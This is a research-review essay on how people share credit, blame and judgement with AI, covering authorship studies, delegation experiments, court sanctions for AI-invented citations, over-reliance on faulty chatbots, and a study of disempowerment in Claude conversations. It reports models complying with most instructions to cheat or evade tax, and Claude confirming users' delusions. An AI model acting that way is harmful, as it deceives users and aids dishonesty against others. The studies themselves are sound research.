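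The largest survey on passive use cannot settle the question either. Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University, had 1,923 working adults in the United States and Canada complete ten simulated work tasks with whatever AI tools they liked. Afterwards, 58% agreed that "AI did most of the thinking", according to ID Quotient (2026), the advisory firm that Baldeo heads. People who accepted the AI's output with little revision reported less confidence in their own reasoning and less ownership of the ideas than people who challenged or changed it (The Star, *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality*, 2026).

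This matches the pattern Lee and colleagues found, but it is only a correlation, and confident people are probably readier to overrule an AI in the first place. Baldeo told reporters that the issue was passive acceptance, not AI use itself, but everyone in the survey used AI, so there is no comparison with working unaided. Overruling the AI also counted as a good sign whether or not the AI was right. The participants were not typical workers either. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* quotes the paper as saying that the researchers sought people who already used these tools routinely, recruiting partly through LinkedIn and direct invitations. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students similarly said they felt less ownership when they outsourced their work, but kept it when they set the goals, revised in their own voice and could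 explain the result.

An experiment with digital art offers better evidence that people can share creative work with an AI and still feel in control. In *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 300 people in China, mostly students, to produce a digital artwork about future cities and nature in one of three ways. Some wrote a concept without AI. Some picked one of several finished images from Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator released in 2023. The rest wrote prompts for the same model, chose styles, generated new versions and selected the one they wanted.

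| Average rating (1–7) | Own concept, no AI | Picked an AI image | Co-creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.37 | 2.97 | 4.59 |
| Psychological ownership | 4.78 | 3.14 | 4.60 |
| Own view of the work's creativity | 4.27 | 3.32 | 4.65 |

Co-creation scored highest on agency and working alone scored highest on ownership, but neither difference between those two groups was statistically significant. Both scored far higher than picking an image, which fits the earlier results on choosing among an AI's proposals. The groups may not have differed as cleanly as intended, because activity records show that people who were supposed only to pick an image still averaged 3.2 prompt changes, style choices and edits.

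The comparison with working alone is also uneven, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because people without AI submitted only a written description, while the co-creation group ended up with a finished image. This difference may also help explain why, in their second experiment, with another 300 people, participants who directed the image generator themselves reported more ownership (4.86) than those who received only limited suggestions from an AI (4.41). Few of these participants had much experience of art or design. For someone who cannot paint, directing an image generator may be the first chance to see an idea as a picture, whereas a trained illustrator would be giving up the drawing.

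## Who is responsible when a person and an AI work together

People who feel less ownership of AI-assisted work might also feel less responsible for it. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, people took less responsibility for ideas they had developed with ChatGPT. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026) cites research in which large AI contributions raised concerns about both ownership and responsibility. However, several ownership questionnaires include questions about responsibility, so measured ownership and responsibility will tend to fall together. Most of these studies also concerned ideas and texts that harmed nobody, and people may judge responsibility differently once something has gone wrong.

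### Blame after a bank's mistake

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the researchers randomly varied whether the other was a second employee or an AI system. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a harmful mistake, but the story didn't indicate which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, where higher scores put more of it on the human (or, in teams of two people, on the first employee). Some participants imagined being this person, while others judged somebody else.

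| Mistake | Participants | Who was judged | Paired with a person | Paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | 302 | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified client finances | 602 (with the next row) | An employee | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers | – | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Loans clients could not repay | 296 | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending | 601 (with the next row) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |
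| Discriminatory lending | – | An employee, "Jo" | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In all four studies, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14. The upper figure is uncertain because the paper gives an average for the falsified finances as 64.6 in one place and 65.6 in another, though its test statistics fit 64.6. The seriousness of the mistake had no detectable effect. People blamed the employee about as much for wrong file numbers, which caused another team some overtime, as for falsifying clients' finances.

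Nyilasy and colleagues emphasise that people assigned this extra responsibility even to themselves, although people usually try to avoid blame. The fourth study shows that they were still trying to avoid it. Participants paired with an AI gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than others gave Jo in the same position, and those paired with a person gave themselves 9.8 points less. Working with an AI raised participants' ratings of themselves and of Jo by about the same amount, so the self-serving gap changed little.

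People also rated their own responsibility near the middle of the scale, at slightly less than half with a human colleague and about half or slightly more with an AI.

But an average near 50 can hide strong disagreement. In the first study, the scores of people paired with an AI had a standard deviation of 33. Answers spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many people must have chosen values near one end or the other. Answers about human pairs varied less in each of the first three studies. An even split is an obvious answer when both team members are human, but when one is an AI, some people seem to think the human must be responsible and others that the AI must be.

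### Why people blame the AI less

Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI because they see the AI as less autonomous. It works within limits that others have set, so the human appears to be the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In the second study, participants also rated the two team members' relative autonomy. The employee scored 17.6 points higher when paired with an AI than when paired with a person, and each additional point of autonomy came with 0.30 more points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, or 44% of the total 12.2-point difference in responsibility.

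This analysis has a common weakness. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, and they used the same kind of slider for both. Participants who had just blamed the employee had a reason to describe the employee as free to decide.

The researchers also tested two other explanations. People paired with an AI did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. People also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, based on questions such as whether it could tell right from wrong, but this had no detectable link to responsibility. The lack of a link is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants rated the teammate's mind on a seven-point scale, which would probably correlate less closely with the responsibility sliders than another slider would.

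The sliders may have produced some of the effect, since they let participants blame only the employee or the software. A participant who thought that software cannot be responsible for anything, and that the bank or the software's supplier was at fault, could not say so, and the nearest option was to move the slider towards the employee.

The studies also have broader limitations. Participants had not actually approved loans and had no jobs at stake, and people may accept blame more readily in a hypothetical scenario than at work. All the scenarios concerned loans, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the difference went in the same direction all four times, but the smallest difference, in the first study, was only moderately convincing by itself (p = 0.036). Nyilasy and colleagues also expect the effect to shrink or reverse if an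 AI has broad authority to act, and companies increasingly give AI agents such authority.

### Cheating through a machine

Experiments on delegation found that people behaved less carefully when they used an AI, although the prospect of blame might be expected to make them more careful. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty in which people see a die roll, report it and receive one cent per point reported. Every participant saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60.

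In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how | What counted as honest | Share of honest people |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Reporting every roll correctly | 95% |
| A program following rules | Telling it to report each number as it was | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choosing the honest one of three sets of examples | about 50% |
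| A program given a goal | Setting a dial to "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

People cheated more when the instructions they gave were vaguer. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. To cheat with rules, a person must write that a roll of two should become a six, whereas a person using the dial only has to turn it some way towards "maximize profit" and the program works out which rolls to change.

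Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% figure. Someone who moved the dial a single notch from that setting counted as a partial cheat. However, the main results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the classification does not account for them.

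Deniability does not explain all of the cheating either. A quarter of the people who wrote rules also cheated, although they had to state the lie as plainly as if telling it themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps having a program submit the report was enough to make some people feel less like liars.

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions could be vague, but the type of instruction did not affect how many did. Many people cheated once they were using the program, but they apparently did not choose to use it in order to cheat.

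Most people now instruct an AI in ordinary language and can be as explicit or vague as they like. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the machine to do what it thought was right and added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". In the third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for both an AI and a human agent. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines for more of it than they asked humans. A fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. People wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

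Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of these instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. AI models complied with about 60% of requests to evade tax. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the comparison shows one way handing work to an AI can increase dishonesty even if people's requests stay the same, because a human assistant often refuses.

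Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The die task gives people a private reason to cheat that many tasks at work do not.

### Why both results can be true

Nyilasy and colleagues measured whom people blame after harm occurs, while Köbis and colleagues measured what people do beforehand. A loan officer could tell an AI to approve as many loans as possible, avoid thinking about how it will do so, and then receive most of the blame when clients cannot repay. She might even accept that blame, since a person who feels less responsible when giving an instruction can still feel responsible after an audit.

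It is also uncertain whether the people who cheated felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions at the end of each study but found no clear pattern, so their account of why vague instructions encourage cheating rests on what people did. The bank scenarios left out what anyone had told the AI to do, so they don't show whether a vague instruction would protect the person who gave it from blame. An experiment could test this by having observers judge people who had used the dial and people who had written out the rules.

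If people cheat more when an instruction lets them ignore the dishonesty, they might take more care when someone else can see what they ask for. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a small study of 20 computer science students. They solved coding problems for 17 minutes in each of three arrangements: alone with an AI, with a partner while each had a separate AI, and with a partner and one AI that both could see. After each task, they rated the statement "I felt responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before applying them" from 1 to 7.

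| | Alone with an AI | Partner, separate AIs | Partner, shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for understanding (1–7) | 2.80 | 2.60 | 6.05 |
| Code written entirely by the AI | 23.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| AI was disruptive (1–7) | 6.01 | 6.18 | 2.71 |
| Subtasks completed | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Students felt more responsible only when their partner could see their exchange with the AI. Having a partner was not enough by itself. One student said that being watched while prompting the AI would require being "more mature" and working out what the code did before pasting it. Another did not want to look reliant on AI in front of a partner.

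The second row complicates this explanation. Students used almost no AI-written code when they had a partner, whether or not they shared the AI. With separate AIs, they felt least responsible for understanding the suggestions, yet they copied as little as when they felt most responsible. Having someone to talk to may have been enough to reduce copying. The estimate of 23.1% is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 4% to 67%.

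A difference of more than three points on a seven-point scale is unusually large, and it comes from one question put to 20 people. The students also found the shared AI much less disruptive, so a general preference for it may have raised their other rating. They had all signed up with someone they already knew, and a stranger or a manager might have had a different effect. Still, the finding suggests that how responsible people feel depends partly on who can see how they use an AI, and employers can change that visibility more easily than they can change an employee's conscience.

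### Courts hold the signatory accountable

Accountability does not depend on these feelings. Lawyers answer for the contents of the documents they submit to a court, and judges have applied this rule to text written by AI since at least *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. A lawyer had relied on ChatGPT, and Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten invented precedents in that case.

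*Fletcher v. Experian* is a leading appeal decision. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief, had not checked the result and had not been open about it when the court asked. According to Legal Newsline, she first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose. She might have avoided the penalty by admitting what had happened.

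The court did not need to decide whether she or the software had written the brief. Another court, in *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), cited the decision for the principle that a lawyer's duty is the same with or without AI. The Sixth Circuit likewise said in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) that lawyers must verify what they submit "no matter the tools attorneys use", as quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

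Accountability can also reach people who had little to do with the text. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two. Here and in *Fletcher*, courts treated people's willingness to accept responsibility as a reason for leniency, but it did not affect whether they had broken the rules.

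Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about parties who relied on material invented by AI. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. The invented material is not limited to precedents. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

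Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves, rather than lawyers, accounted for most of the American cases in the total. The total also can't show whether sanctions work. As more people use AI, the number of cases could keep growing even while the share of faulty filings falls. The database includes only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about.

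### Overseers who cannot oversee

Lawmakers also want people to supervise AI systems that make or shape important decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that assesses creditworthiness, so the Act would cover many systems like the imagined bank's. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which now start to apply in December 2027.

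Article 14 sets out for companies what the overseer must be able to do, but unlike the rule for lawyers, it does not make the overseer personally liable for the system's mistakes. In practice, though, a company that has named an overseer has an obvious person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

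Suppose a loan officer has to approve or overrule 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. If the AI discriminates against an ethnic group, she may never notice, because she sees one file at a time and the pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. An auditor finds it a year later, and her name is on every approval. The experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that her coworkers would hold her more responsible than if she had worked with another person, and that she might agree with them. The researchers warn of unfair blame and recommend that companies record who could override what, so that responsibility matches actual control.

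The objection is much weaker against the sanctions on lawyers. A lawyer can look up a cited case to confirm it exists, which takes far less time than writing the brief. Holding people responsible for errors they could easily have caught gives them a good reason to check. But the loan officer could not find the pattern by checking harder, so holding her responsible gives her nothing useful to do. A bank could give her the combined figures for all applicants, or make someone else responsible for reviewing them.

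Training overseers in how a system works may not be enough either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with deliberate language errors. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it worked. The better-informed group found the assistant easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors and they tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The result is tentative, because a pilot with eight people had pointed in the opposite direction, and spotting grammatical errors is a limited test of oversight. But it suggests that a company could meet the requirement to explain its system and end up with less careful overseers.

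### Is an author whoever can answer for the work?

Responsibility may also help settle who the author is. In a dispute on Danish television, the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg that he had not written his own autobiography, because he had used AI. Bjerre (2026) replies in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that her view measures authorship by how much of the thinking took place in one person's head. No writer would do well by that measure, since everyone uses inherited language and ideas and gets help from editors and colleagues. Following the French theorists Roland Barthes and Michel Foucault, Bjerre argues that an author is the person who can answer for a text.

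This standard requires more than signing one's name. Bjerre thinks AI does harm when people lose the ability to understand, evaluate and redirect the work. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had to answer to the court for her brief, but she could not defend precedents that did not exist. She was accountable for the text without being its author in Bjerre's sense. Wei and colleagues surveyed someone in a similar position, who neither understood an AI-written codebase nor felt responsible for it. Thorborg has a better claim to authorship, because he can judge better than anyone else whether the book describes his life correctly.

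The argument's weakness is that people can often answer for things they did not write. A minister may understand and defend every line of a speech, but most people would still say that the speechwriter wrote it. Stampe complained about who had done the writing, while Bjerre's definition concerns who can answer for the text. Readers of an autobiography may care about both, since they want the facts to be right and may also want to hear the person's own voice.

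For schools, employers and courts, whether the writer can answer for the text is usually a more useful test than who thought of each sentence. They can rarely find out who thought of what, and the writer may not remember. But they can ask the writer to explain the argument, say where the evidence came from and defend the choices in the text.

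## Accepting AI answers without checking them

Skipping a check, as the lawyer in *Fletcher* did, can be careless or sensible, depending on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm an error would do. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles, to measure how often people skip the check.

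### A chatbot that was secretly wrong half the time

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In an invented example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much is the pen? The answer is 10 cents, which makes the notebook $2.10. Most people think of 20 cents, but then the notebook would cost $2.20 and the two together $2.40.

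In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone. Another 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. If the notebook puzzle was among those it was told to get wrong, the chatbot would have explained confidently why the pen costs 20 cents.

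| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 points when its answers were right and lowered it by 14 points when they were wrong. People opened the chat for only a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

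The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer without help. People consulted the faulty chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was available, and their accuracy across all those puzzles was 14.3 points lower. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 faulty ones they requested (14.3 / 0.528). They accepted about 80 of those 100, so only about a third of the accepted answers replaced a right one. Schemmer and colleagues designed their narrower measure of over-reliance to distinguish such replacements from errors people would have made anyway.

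### Confidence, deadlines and pay

People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall than people working alone (77% compared with 65%). Some of this extra confidence was justified, because they solved about 51% of the puzzles across right and wrong advice, compared with 46% for people working alone. But their confidence was 12 points higher, while their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to receive more faulty answers were not detectably less confident, so they seem not to have noticed the errors.

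The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants could use a chatbot on all but one puzzle, and on that one the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the deadline was 71.3% when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Correct advice helped people under the deadline do far better than unaided people with unlimited time, though those who chose to use the chatbot may differ from those who didn't. There was no clear sign that the deadline made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

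The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested pay combined with feedback. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from faulty advice, not just more suspicious.

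Even so, participants with pay and feedback accepted well over half of the faulty answers. The gap in accuracy between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong hardly narrowed, from 38 points to 36. A faulty chatbot lowered their accuracy by 19 points relative to working alone, compared with 12 points for participants without pay and feedback. The drop was larger because they solved more puzzles unaided. This comparison is rough, since each person tackled only one puzzle without the chatbot. The participants with pay and feedback were also at their own computers with money at stake, and some may have looked up answers despite instructions not to.

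Shaw and Nave always combined the pay with the feedback, so the experiment can't establish which of them helped.

### Telling surrender from offloading

Someone who offloads part of the notebook puzzle might write down the equation, ask the chatbot to solve it and add up the two prices to check the result, while someone who surrenders pastes in the puzzle and copies the reply. If the chatbot is right, both submit 10 cents, and no one can tell from the answer alone which of them was thinking.

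Shaw and Nave classified only the cases in which someone consulted a faulty chatbot. Across the three experiments, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, which the researchers counted as cognitive surrender. People rejected the answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, which counted as offloading, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%. When people received pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

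These labels go beyond the data. A person who thought hard about the pen, settled on 20 cents and then got the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered, although the chatbot hadn't influenced their answer. A person who ignored the chatbot's reply and did all the work alone would count as having offloaded it. The 73.2% is a solid estimate of how often people submitted a wrong answer they had just been given, but how much they thought first is a guess.

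People who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, accepted fewer of the faulty answers. People with more trust in AI accepted more of them. This gives some support to the idea that thinking affects whether people accept faulty answers, but better reasoners are also more likely to know the answer already, which makes a wrong one easier to spot.

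### When checking is worth the trouble

The most serious objection to calling this behaviour a failure is that trusting a usually reliable source is reasonable. Someone who has found ChatGPT reliable for months has good reason to believe its answer to a puzzle, and participants had no warning that anyone had tampered with it. Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

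Even the sabotaged chatbot helped overall. In the unpaid part of the third experiment, people solved 49.6% of the puzzles when they had the chatbot, compared with 42.4% on the one they did alone. Only the people who received both pay and feedback did no better with it (63.3% compared with 64.2%).

A short calculation shows when trust of this kind stops being sensible. Let r be the AI's reliability (the share of its answers that are right), d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an error that slips through, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

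(1 − r) × d × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. Suppose the parks department employee gets a figure for her litter report from an AI. A check costs $2 of her time and catches 60% of errors.

| Reliability | Loss from an error | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $100 | $3.00 | $2 | Yes |
| 0.99 | $100 | $0.60 | $2 | No |
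| 0.99 | $1,000 | $6.00 | $2 | Yes |

With $100 at stake, checking the AI's answer is no longer worth the cost once the AI is right more than about 96.7% of the time. If she will use the answer to decide on a $1,000 order, she should check it even if it comes from the better model.

The formula also explains some of the experimental results. Unpaid participants lost nothing by being wrong, so unless they cared about the puzzles for their own sake, L was zero and no check was worth making. Paid participants stood to lose 20 cents, leaving aside the lottery. If they believed that the chatbot was right 95% of the time and that they would catch 60% of its errors by checking, each check was worth 0.6 cents, or $1.44 an hour at 15 seconds a check. Pay alone might therefore have changed little. Once participants had learned from feedback that the chatbot was wrong half the time, the same check was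 worth 6 cents, or $14.40 an hour.

The formula overstates the benefit of checking because it assumes that people who check never reject a right answer. People in the first experiment rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones. At those rates, if an AI were right 95% of the time, they would catch about one of the five errors in every 100 answers and reject about seven right answers. They would probably reject fewer right answers from an AI that accurate, but being more sceptical doesn't help someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

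### Trust without feedback

Trusting a reliable source makes sense only if people can find out when it isn't reliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do find out. In the third of four experiments, 420 psychology students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then received advice on five of them. Some chatted for up to five minutes with an LLM instructed to argue for a given answer, and others saw only a one-line hint.

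On the first four questions, the LLM argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given and felt sure of. The students' average confidence in these answers was 95%. The researchers told half of the students the correct answer after each question.

| Students who gave up a right answer after a conversation | LLM right four times | LLM wrong four times |
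|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Students who could see the LLM's record responded to it sensibly. Those who could not see it followed an LLM that had misled them four times about as often as one that had been right (48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be chance). This partly supports the objection, because people do adjust their trust when they have the evidence. But most users ask about things they don't know and may never learn whether the answer was right.

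The table also shows a danger of well-earned trust, since the students most easily talked out of a right answer were those who had watched the LLM be right four times in a row. Hints without any argument worked much less well, persuading 25% of the students who had seen the LLM be right four times and 6% of those who had seen it be wrong four times. So the LLM's arguments seem to have influenced students in addition to its record.

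An LLM told to argue for a falsehood as persuasively as possible is more dangerous than one that errs by accident, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. But an AI may also mislead people on purpose, for instance if someone who profits from the answer has set it up. In the formula, all errors are accidental, but deliberate ones are likely to occur where the stakes are highest. In the first experiment, students whose LLM got the first four questions wrong noticed that it was unreliable, but found it about equally plausible that it was mistaken and that it had been instructed to deceive them.

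### How reliable are the models of 2026?

A chatbot that fails half the time does not represent the best current models well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

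The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four correctly on every one of several tries. By that standard, the five best averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of this gap comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure therefore matters to someone who needs several answers to all be right, but it doesn't mean that the models are less reliable on any one question than the single-try score suggests.

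With the parks employee's numbers, checking one answer from a model that is right 97% of the time saves an expected $1.80, slightly less than the $2 it costs. Suppose she needs a set of related figures, one error anywhere would cost her $100, and the chance of at least one error is 14.2%, as in the exam's stricter test. A check that catches 60% of errors then saves about $8.50. That would cover four separate checks at $2 each, and one quick look over the whole set would cost much less than it saves.

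These reliability figures apply only to the exam's own questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam contains more traps than everyday requests do. It also leaves out hard professional questions, on which a model may do better or worse. To use the formula, a user needs the model's reliability on the question at hand, and a general score can be a poor guide to that. For example, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user has more reason to check what a model reads off a photograph than what it does with a short text.

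The mug question is also quick to check. Anyone can count the mugs in a few seconds and will nearly always be right, so d is close to 1 and c is a few cents. Checking tasks like this remains worthwhile at 97% and even 99% reliability. Checking is much less useful for a long legal or statistical argument that the user can't follow, because d is then close to zero. A second source or an expert would help more than extra attention.

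### Beliefs, values and decisions in real conversations

The formula assumes that an answer is right or wrong and that the loss can be estimated. But people also ask chatbots whether their partner is manipulative, or what to write to an estranged brother. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that people were handing over such judgements. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

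Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation with an AI can contribute to any of these.

| Kind of disempowerment potential | The risk | What counted as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
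| Value judgement distortion | The AI's values replace the user's own | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The researchers had Claude models read the 1.5 million private conversations because doing it themselves would have been impractical and intrusive. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. All the examples come from summaries the models wrote of groups of similar conversations.

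Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers calculate that at a hundred million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for reality distortion.

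In the conversations with reality distortion potential, users mostly brought a belief with them and the AI agreed with it, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants took answers to puzzles from the chatbot. Some users thought that relatives or intelligence services were following them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as evidence. The AI invented claims outright much less often. A user who wants a belief confirmed is unlikely to check the AI's confirmation, even when checking is easy.

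In action distortion, users come closer to handing control to the AI. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, and they came back for the next instruction.

### What "potential" leaves unproved

A rating of potential is based on a conversation and doesn't measure what happened to the person afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that in a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, and so could harm the patient's interests, but most doctors don't. Likewise, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult message may send it, rewrite it or delete it, and a message they send may say exactly what they wanted. A transcript seldom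 shows which of these happened, and it rarely reveals the values the message is supposed to fit.

The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm, such as regret or a drastic step based on a false belief. Some users, for example, had sent messages drafted by the AI and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not come back to tell the chatbot. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that Claude caused the harm. A person who already believed in a conspiracy might have confronted their neighbours anyway.

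The ratings add to the uncertainty. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small error rates also matter because severe reality distortion potential is so rare. If the model had mistakenly given that label to just 50 in every 100,000 conversations, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 76 it found. Sharma and colleagues say the method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

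The rise over time is less certain than the December rates. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common in these interactions, particularly after May 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

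However, people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of conversations they rate may have changed. For example, as models improved, fewer people would have had a reason to complain about failed code, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated. New Claude models came out around the time of the increase, but the increase built up over several months, and the data can't show whether the new models caused it.

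### User approval and autonomy

In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds. This is a problem for companies that train models on user approval, because the models could learn to confirm beliefs and issue verdicts.

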